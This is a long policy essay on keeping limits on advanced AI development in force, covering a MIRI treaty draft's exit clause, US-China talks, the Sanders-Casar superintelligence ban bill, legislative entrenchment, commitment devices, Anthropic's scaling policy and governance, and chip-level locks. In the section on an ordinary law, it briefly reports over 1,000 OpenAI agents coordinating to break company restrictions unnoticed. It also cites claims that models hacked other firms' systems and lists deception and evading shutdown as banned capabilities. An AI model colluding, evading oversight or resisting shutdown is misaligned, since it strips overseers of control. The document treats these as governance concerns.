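Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions for withdrawal go "beyond what we readily find in the historical record". The Chemical Weapons Convention, from which they take the phrase about extraordinary events, requires only 90 days' notice. Miotti's 2023 treaty proposal uses the same phrase and requires six months' notice and a written explanation, but it would let a country that leaves keep all its chips.

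In other respects the 2023 draft was stricter. It also set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹, but it prohibited using and possessing models above the ceiling as well as developing them. It would therefore have banned GPT-4, which came out that year and took more than 10²⁵ FLOP by MIRI's account. The parties were to review the ceiling every year until a future international agency took over the task, but the text gave no voting rule for changing the ceiling. Compared with the 2023 draft, the MIRI draft places fewer demands on a country when it joins but far more when it leaves.

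### What the law of treaties adds

The Vienna Convention sets the rules for leaving a treaty that has none of its own. China is a party to it. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's provisions as customary law.

Article 54 would let a state leave the MIRI draft under the terms of its exit clause, or at any time if every party agreed. Article 56 restricts withdrawal from treaties without an exit clause and requires at least 12 months' notice where it allows withdrawal. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, the UN Secretary-General replied that this did not appear possible unless every other party agreed.

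A treaty without a withdrawal clause can therefore be harder to leave lawfully than one with a strict exit clause. Still, states may be more willing to sign an AI treaty if they know how to leave it, and an exit clause can require a departing state to give up its chips, which the Vienna Convention would not do. The timing in Article XV is also sound, because a withdrawing state remains a party until its notice period ends and would still be legally bound to cooperate while inspectors dismantled its clusters.

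Article 62 allows a state to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but the conditions are narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. A state that caused the change by breaking the treaty cannot rely on it.

A party might claim that the treaty no longer made sense if a country outside it came close to building ASI, or if researchers found a way to train powerful models on a few ordinary computers. The party would have trouble showing that nobody had foreseen these events, because the MIRI draft was written with both in mind and provides for regular reviews. Courts are also reluctant to accept such claims. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a treaty on building dams on the Danube,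 even though communism had collapsed and knowledge of the environmental effects had improved since the treaty was signed in 1977.

A state that caught another party cheating would have a stronger case under Article 60, which can allow it to suspend a treaty after a serious breach. But Article XV makes no exception for this situation. If China secretly trained a forbidden model and the United States gave notice in response, Article XV would still require the United States to surrender or disable its chips. American lawyers would surely argue that China's breach released them from that duty. It would be better for the treaty to settle this question in advance.

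A state that leaves the treaty is no longer bound by its promises under it, including its promise not to treat action under Article XII as aggression. The UN Charter allows force with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft claims that self-defence can include strikes to prevent ASI, but many lawyers would reject such a broad reading. Where a treaty conflicts with the Charter, the Charter prevails.

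### Would a state accept such an exit clause?

The clause would burden most countries less than it seems to. The draft denies AI chips to countries that stay outside, so a small state that leaves ends up roughly where it would have been had it never joined. If the coalition could keep chips from outsiders, signing would give such a state years of access it would otherwise lack. Signing would be a harder decision for South Korea or the Netherlands. Leaving would mean giving up equipment that a large part of their export industry depends on, and they would have no vote on the amendments that might make them want to leave.

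The United States and China would give up the most under a clause that makes the treaty hard to leave, and nobody could force them to accept it. Each might still accept it to stop the other from leaving. An American government that expected China to withdraw within a few years would gain little from a treaty that was easy to leave, even if an easy exit also suited the United States. The same is true of a Chinese government that expected the United States to withdraw.

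Still, neither government could be confident that the other would follow the withdrawal procedure. A state that wanted to race would do better to stay in and cheat, or to break the treaty openly and start training, than to give a year's notice and invite inspectors to dismantle its data centres. The withdrawal clause would therefore be hardest on a law-abiding government with an honest reason to leave. Against a state that cheated or openly broke the treaty, the coalition would have to rely on Article XII. The draft's precedents for military action are Israeli and American strikes on Iran and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and a threat to bomb data centres in the United States or China, which have them, would be much harder to believe.

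Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country disable the other's chips. They also admit that keeping the chips makes a quick breakout possible. If the parties destroyed their chips and dismantled the supply chain at the outset, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but far fewer governments would sign.

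A milder exit clause would probably have a better chance of being adopted. It could excuse a state that left after another state's proven breach, or let it store its chips under joint guard and recover them if the agreement collapsed. A body other than the Council would have to judge the breach, because the accused country could block a finding there.

### Talks between the United States and China

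MIRI's staged plan begins with joint declarations and limited information sharing, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate limits they could verify only after those stages. By late November 2026 they had taken a few of the early steps.

In September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced that the talks would be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) both describe the purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", but the American text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the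 Chinese text calls it AI.

In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could prepare officials for later inspections, but it doesn't commit either side to hold back a model that performs badly in the tests.

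Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Washington had just tightened its restrictions on chip exports, and Beijing was threatening to retaliate. A treaty like MIRI's would require China to declare all its large chip clusters to a rival that is trying to limit how many China has.

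At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that day, Trump publicly opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position rules out the MIRI draft for now, but it may leave room for narrower promises between the two countries. On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That agreement covers the use of AI and does not limit training.

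These understandings depend heavily on the two men who made them. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump has two years left in office.

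## The case for an ordinary law now

A country can pass a law restricting AI without China's consent or a constitutional amendment. In most legislatures a simple majority is enough, and the law can take effect immediately.

Supporters of a US law want it before the next generation of models arrives. In July 2026 more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The senator's office also lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause or halt development if they could not keep it safe, and accuses all three of racing ahead instead. Prosecutors could enforce a statutory limit whether or not a company had promised to respect it.

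A statute may also become harder to repeal with age, as Social Security did. An AI agency would employ inspectors who know the industry better than members of Congress do. Companies that had spent heavily to meet its rules might not want newcomers to escape them.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee in November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

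The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The ban would cover developing, deploying, possessing or funding a superintelligent system, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. Their summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" people at most mental work, but their release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says "exceeds". The earlier wording would have permanently banned a system that only equals people, while the later wording would let a new federal department approve it. The summary also included any system that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, which the release does not mention.

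A system can also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, no matter how it compares with people at other tasks. Critics doubt that officials could apply either test reliably.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. HK01 adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This provision could affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. In arguing for the bill, its sponsors say that existing models have already hacked into other companies' systems.

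The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The 10,000-chip data centre described earlier would reach that total in about 29 days. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year and could lower it as algorithms improved. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public.

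*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed pause would end once a Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Opponents in Congress couldn't end the pause by refusing to fund the department, because that would prolong it. The president would have more influence because he would appoint the department's secretary. He could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and having the secretary write weak rules, or prolong it by leaving some posts empty.

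After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before starting development and obtain final approval before releasing the model to the public. A board of experts would advise the department. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that officials could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable.

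A single cabinet department, whose head the president can dismiss, could authorise advanced AI below the level of superintelligence. Repealing the law might take the votes of 60 senators, but a company would need only the department's approval to train a larger model. The ban on superintelligence is stricter, because the published accounts of the bill mention no exception. A secretary who wanted to allow such a system would have to decide that it didn't meet the definition.

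Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could people acting outside a company. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its permission to operate and forfeit its assets, and the government could dissolve it. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

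The law would leave foreign developers free to continue, but it would direct the department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

### Votes to pass the bill and votes to repeal it

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, following the November 2026 midterm elections. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

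A bill needs a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate going indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it, a tactic called the filibuster. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override the veto.

| Step | Votes needed if every member votes | Democrats from January 2027 | Republican votes also needed |
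|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat supports the bill, which is unlikely. Its sponsors come from the party's progressive wing, and Lau and colleagues describe the party's AI plans as still unclear. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants the pause and the ban to top the agenda on the first day. But even the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

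The election is weak evidence of support for a ban. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that communities passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, mostly over electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People who object to a nearby data centre may have no view on how large a model should be.

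Trump would almost certainly veto the bill, because his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Overriding him would take the votes of every Democrat, 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Without those votes, the bill would have to wait for a new president in January 2029. If that president supported it and the numbers in Congress stayed the same, the sponsors would need only four Republican senators. Before then, they could try to attach a smaller part of the bill, such as a duty to report large training runs, to a defence or spending bill that Trump wanted to sign.

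The obstacles that hold up the bill now would protect the ban once it became law. Suppose Congress enacts it in 2029, and opponents win the presidency, the House and 53 Senate seats in 2032. They would still need seven more senators to end debate on repeal. If the president instead supported the ban, opponents would have to override a veto, which 34 senators or 146 representatives could prevent.

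In Levinson and Sachs's terms, the ban would be harder to change than under majority rule, but no harder to undo than to create. The protection would also depend on a Senate rule that a majority of senators can remove. A simple majority of senators ended the 60-vote requirement for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. If Democrats did the same for legislation to pass the ban, the next Republican majority could repeal it without any Democratic votes.

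Some budget measures are exempt from the filibuster. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, but later that year they cut its tax penalty for going without insurance to zero in a tax bill that passed the Senate 51 to 48. The AI ban would be harder to weaken this way because its main penalties are criminal, but a simple majority could try to cut the money for inspections.

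### The British bill

The bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, which Perrigo reported on in TIME, would face fewer hurdles if the government backed it. The House of Commons has no filibuster like the US Senate's, the monarch by convention approves whatever Parliament passes, and the House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year. But ministers control most of the Commons' time, and bills the government doesn't support rarely become law.

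The bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who compared such a system to a rogue power inside the country's data centres, able to seize control of critical infrastructure. He argued that Britain could not be truly sovereign if it allowed anyone to develop one. ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

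A British ban would also be easier to repeal than an American one. If a party that opposed the ban won the next election, it might need only a majority of one in the Commons to repeal it, although the Lords could delay repeal. The benefit to Britain would also depend on what the United States did, because several of the leading developers are based there.

### Why one legislature cannot normally bind the next

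The sponsors of either bill could add a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal. Under the usual rule in both countries, such a clause does not bind a later legislature, which has the same lawmaking power as the earlier one and can repeal the clause together with the ban. The US Supreme Court stated the general principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810, although it also held that a legislature cannot simply take back property rights that an earlier one has granted.

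Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Commons to call an early election. On 28 October 2019, a motion by Boris Johnson's government to call one got 299 votes to 70, far short of the 434 it needed. The next day, the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date. The bill got 438 votes but needed only a simple majority of those voting.

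The Affordable Care Act contained a similar device. It created a board to hold down spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and barred both chambers from considering changes to the board's special procedures. The act let Congress abolish the board only through a resolution in 2017, which needed the votes of three-fifths of all members of each chamber. No such resolution passed, but in February 2018 Congress abolished the board in an ordinary budget law. The repeal stood even though the law won 240 votes in the House, fewer than the 261 needed for three-fifths.

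In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that the usual rule is wrong and that nothing in the US Constitution stops Congress from protecting a statute against repeal by a simple majority. Legislatures already bind their successors when they borrow money, sign contracts or create agencies, and Posner and Vermeule see no good reason to allow those methods while forbidding a direct one. Protection against repeal could also make a government's promises more believable.

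The comparison with borrowing is imperfect, because a later Congress can raise taxes or cut other spending to deal with inherited debt, but an entrenched statute would take away part of its power to make law. Partly in reply to Posner and Vermeule, Rappaport and McGinnis propose that an entrenched measure should need a supermajority to pass. Without that requirement, a narrow majority that expected to lose the next election could lock in its whole programme before leaving office.

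American courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view. If they did, supporters of a ban on superintelligence could protect it without building a larger coalition. But opponents of limits could use the same power, as they could with an unamendable clause, for instance to forbid licensing of AI models. For now, an American ban would have to rely on the ordinary hurdles to repeal and whatever support it gained after it passed.

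### How long statutes last

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how soon Congress changes major laws and found that political conditions at the time of passage still mattered years later. Congress tended to amend laws sooner if they had passed under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber. A ban that passed over Trump's veto, or that he signed as part of a bargain, would start out with that higher risk of early amendment.

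Amending a law can strengthen it as well as weaken it, so this finding doesn't show that such a ban would fail. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, gives a closer measure. It studied federal domestic programmes created since 1971 and found that Congress was more likely to end a programme when the party makeup of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created it. If that holds for AI, four Republican votes for the ban would be worth more than a way around the filibuster, because some Republicans would later have their own votes to defend. Both studies deal mostly with ordinary domestic policy, though, and few of those laws forbid an industry to build its next product.

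In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the arrangements that supported the old policy and give people reasons to invest in the new one. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks to suit the new market, which made going back impractical. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the committees and lobbyists that had produced those breaks remained, and Congress soon raised rates and added new breaks.

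A pause on AI would be more like the tax reform. The companies would keep their data centres, researchers and lobbyists, and every month of delay would give them another reason to seek repeal. The charter system might fare better, because a company that held a charter would defend the requirement if it made it harder for rivals to compete. But the company would also press the department to approve its own larger models, so the supporters a statute creates may protect the agency without protecting the limit.

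### Atomic energy after 1946

The United States has taken a powerful new technology out of private hands before. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the material that fuels bombs and reactors and of the plants that produced it, and barred private companies from owning power reactors.

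That monopoly lasted eight years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1953 Britain was building a nuclear power station. American companies wanted to enter the business, and many politicians feared that the country would fall behind. Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build and run reactors under licences from the Commission. Senators who wanted the government to build the power stations held up the bill for about two weeks, but they won only amendments. The government gave up its monopoly on owning reactor fuel in 1964.

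The 1954 act kept the ban on private nuclear weapons, which is still in force. It also kept the Commission, but required it to promote nuclear power as well as regulate its safety. Critics complained that the two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave its safety work to a separate regulator.

The Sanders–Casar bill similarly combines a permanent ban on the most dangerous product with a looser system for the rest. The atomic precedent suggests that the ban might outlast the pause and that rivalry with another country could quickly lead to licences. But a power company has no use for a bomb, and the government was the only lawful customer for one. A superintelligent system might come from the same companies and data centres as an ordinary model, and anyone might want to buy its services. There was also no established private nuclear industry to oppose the 1946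 act, whereas an AI ban would face opposition from some of the richest companies in the world from the start.

### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act shows how easily legislators can loosen a law before it takes full effect. The act entered into force in August 2024 and gave companies two years to prepare for most of its duties on high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

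The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU took about eight months to postpone part of the act, after taking more than three years to pass it.

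EU laws of this kind are hard to pass. They need a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. These requirements didn't prevent the delay, because enough governments and members of the Parliament wanted it. The law that introduced the delay also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so legislators had not turned against regulation in general.

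The postponed duties had few defenders. Companies that had not yet paid to comply had reason to welcome a delay, and the people the rules would protect had not yet benefited from them. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in force. This favours a limit that takes effect as soon as it passes, as the American pause would, over one that gives companies two years to lobby against it.

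## The case for commitments outside the law

A constitution depends on courts to enforce it, and a treaty depends on partners willing to punish a breach. A government that can ignore both may still keep a promise to limit AI development if breaking it would be physically difficult or would put money, reputation or equipment at risk. Supporters of non-legal commitments try to create those conditions in advance.

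Such commitments can also be made sooner than a treaty. A company can adopt a rule at one board meeting, and a government can move chips abroad without waiting for dozens of states to ratify an agreement.

### Five ways to back a promise

Patell and Guest sort these measures into five types. Their paper is about a promise not to threaten other states, and they treat a decision not to build superintelligence as a separate strategy, so applying the types to limits on development extends their work.

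Four of the types work through losses to the government. They differ in when the losses occur and whether their size depends on how the government behaves. The fifth, a foreclosure guarantee, removes the option of breaking the promise.

| Type | When the government pays | Does breaking the promise cost more than keeping it? | Example for a limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A president publicly promises to respect a training ceiling and loses credibility if the government breaks it |
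| Sunk costs | Now | No | The government pays to fit data centres with monitoring equipment |
| Installment costs | Later, often every year | No | The government funds a permanent staff of inspectors |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some or all of it returned for good behaviour | Yes | The government places chips in another country, which may seize them after a breach |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Varies | Breaking it is impossible or nearly so | The government uses only chips that cannot work together on a large training run |

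Real measures often mix these types. Monitoring equipment is a sunk cost, for example, but it also makes cheating easier to detect.

Simple algebra shows why the types differ in strength. Suppose a government has already spent *s* on monitoring equipment, and that breaking a training limit would gain it *V* but incur a penalty *m*. It ends up with *V* − *m* − *s* if it breaks the limit and −*s* if it keeps it. Because *s* appears in both results, it cancels out, and the government does better to keep its promise only if *m* is larger than *V*. Installment costs cancel out in the same way.

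Spending of this kind could still reveal something about a government's intentions if insincere governments were unwilling to pay. Patell and Guest doubt that it would reveal much in their setting, because an aggressive state gains more from its rivals' trust than an honest one does and so would pay at least as much to win it. Similarly, a government that planned to break a training limit might willingly fund a safety institute if that persuaded its rival to hold back.

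A large enough penalty avoids this problem. In Patell and Guest's model of tying hands, such a penalty leads both kinds of government to make the promise and keep it, so the rival never learns which kind it is dealing with but doesn't need to.

### Penalties that become too small

The power shift problem arises because *V* can grow after the government has fixed *m*. Suppose a government would forfeit $100 billion worth of chips if it broke a limit. That is enough to deter it if a forbidden model would be worth $50 billion to it, but far too little if ten years later the model would be worth $1 trillion.

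The penalty can also weaken. Other countries punish a broken promise by refusing trade or cooperation, and a state with a commanding lead in AI might no longer need either. Patell and Guest also question whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

As remedies, they suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But it is hard to imagine a government giving up a decisive military advantage to recover artefacts, and a deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible.

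The type shift problem grows with each change of government. If each new administration had a one-in-four chance of wanting to break the limit, the chance that three in a row would want to keep it would be about 42 per cent. Appointing officials with a record of restraint would help only while they stayed in their posts and kept their views. Regular diplomacy can give rivals fresh evidence about a government's aims, but they still will not know who will win the next election.

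A penalty applies to whoever holds office, so it survives a change of government better than goodwill does. But a new government may value the forbidden model more, and the old penalty may then be too small to deter it. A foreclosure guarantee, if it worked, would keep the option closed even if the gain grew or a new president took office.

Limits on training may be easier to make believable than the promise Patell and Guest discuss. A state that already had overwhelming AI could use it suddenly, and perhaps nobody could punish it afterwards. A large training run takes weeks or months, so other states may have time to respond before the model exists. This favours penalties that take effect quickly, such as seizing chips, over sanctions that work slowly.

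Patell and Guest also argue that a commitment does not have to be perfect. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or may expect to catch up later, so modest reassurance for a limited period could be enough to prevent a war. The same uncertainty could help a training limit, but it would help less if a single successful breach could cause a catastrophe.

### What AI companies have promised

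AI companies have bound themselves mainly through public promises, and Anthropic has also changed who controls its board. The people who made these commitments can undo most of them.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The board, in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | On the day it publishes a new version |
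| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and stockholders together, or a supermajority of stockholders alone; under the 2026 structure, the founders can overrule it with the employees | As soon as they have the votes, allowing for any notice of a meeting |
| Pledges to admit embedded evaluators | Each company for itself | At once, unless a contract requires notice |
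| White House Accord | Each company for itself | At once |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts the strongest promise, which Anthropic made in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for dropping the pause commitment.

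Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains why the company changed its promise to pause. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument against a company acting alone, but Anthropic's competitors could have made it in 2023, when Anthropic first promised to pause.

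Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risks, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Under the policy, the company would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

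These promises depend on how Anthropic defines a model that can automate research, and it revised that definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if it merely offsets a slowdown that has other causes. Anthropic may have good technical reasons for that wording, but being able to change the definition also lets it loosen the promises.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all of them weakened the policy. The 29 April version let the Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

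Under the policy, both the board and the Trust must approve Anthropic's risk report when the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers already create similar risks. But the board can remove this requirement without the Trust's approval, as long as it consults the Trust first.

The remaining protection is reputation, and several of the company's rules make a breach easier to notice. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. These rules would expose a company that secretly ignored its policy, but they offer little protection if it openly changes the policy.

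In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments in February, and that some concluded safety promises from AI companies were worthless. The company kept growing anyway. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his review of the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. These figures don't show how much dropping the promise hurt the company, but it would now have far more money at stake in any future pause.

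However, the company owes cloud providers around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If a limit stopped it from training larger models, it would still have to pay, although it could use much of the computing capacity to serve customers. These contracts make a promise by the company to pause less believable.

### Who controls Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a design in which five trustees with no financial interest in the company run the Trust. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To protect a limit on training, it would mostly have to work through the directors it chose.

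*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, as could the trustees and directors until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent.

The supermajority needed to change the Trust grows over time, on the reasoning that the company will need firmer commitments as its technology becomes more powerful. This responds to the power shift problem, since the Trust becomes harder to change as the reasons to change it grow stronger. Stockholders can still change it, however. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post, examined the thresholds in the company's charter and still found reasons for concern about the Trust. Fortune (2026) described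 a paper that highlighted the investors' power to terminate the Trust by a supermajority.

The 2026 prospectus gives a majority of the company's seven founders (four while all seven remain) control of a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Public shareholders together have at most 49.9 per cent, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The founders therefore control the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

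This protects the company from outside investors who want faster growth, but a limit still depends on the founders' aims. The founders could become more or less cautious than the Trust.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone and the founders' share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, a structure that companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company at that point, but he sees it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Even if the Trust lasts, then, limits on AI development might not.

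Part of OpenAI's structure rests on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. A commentator quoted by Fortune said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement should its structure make a stock market listing difficult. Public officials would have to agree to the change, which makes the agreement harder to alter than a policy that OpenAI's own board can rewrite.

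### Evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic keeps to that position in its prospectus and leaves slowing down for the industry to do together.

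Either company could send its evaluators away at once unless a contract prevented it. Doing so just before a large training run would look suspicious, particularly if the evaluators were free to speak about it. But a promise to admit evaluators doesn't by itself give them the power to stop a run.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can withdraw or stop complying at any time. The most likely penalty is the displeasure of the White House, which would matter little if the president stopped caring about the accord or his successor didn't care about it.

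### Chips that need permission

AI chips could be designed to make a promise harder to break. In one design, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, a digital message that expires after a set time. Each approving party signs the licence with a secret key, and the chip stops if a new licence doesn't arrive before the old one expires.

If five parties hold keys and the chip needs signatures from all five, any one of them can stop it. If it needs only three, any three can approve its use, and it takes three refusals to stop it. Requiring fewer signatures also makes accidental shutdowns less likely. If each party independently failed to respond 1 per cent of the time, a five-signature rule would fail at about one renewal in 20, and a three-signature rule at about one in 100,000.

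A mutual shut-off arrangement would let chips run normally until another party sent a command to stop them. If someone blocked that command, the chips would keep running, so a cheating government could finish its training run. Chips that need a licence to run would stop if someone blocked the licence, so an attacker could shut down a data centre that had broken no rule.

Both arrangements commit a country's supply of computing, and a simple version would block the forbidden training run but also stop hospitals and businesses from using AI. A more precise lock would have to detect what the chips were doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a secure processor that could check a chip's work or control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

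A simpler method would limit how fast chips can exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to the outside. This group could still run a model that answers text questions, but it could not work efficiently with other groups on a large training run.

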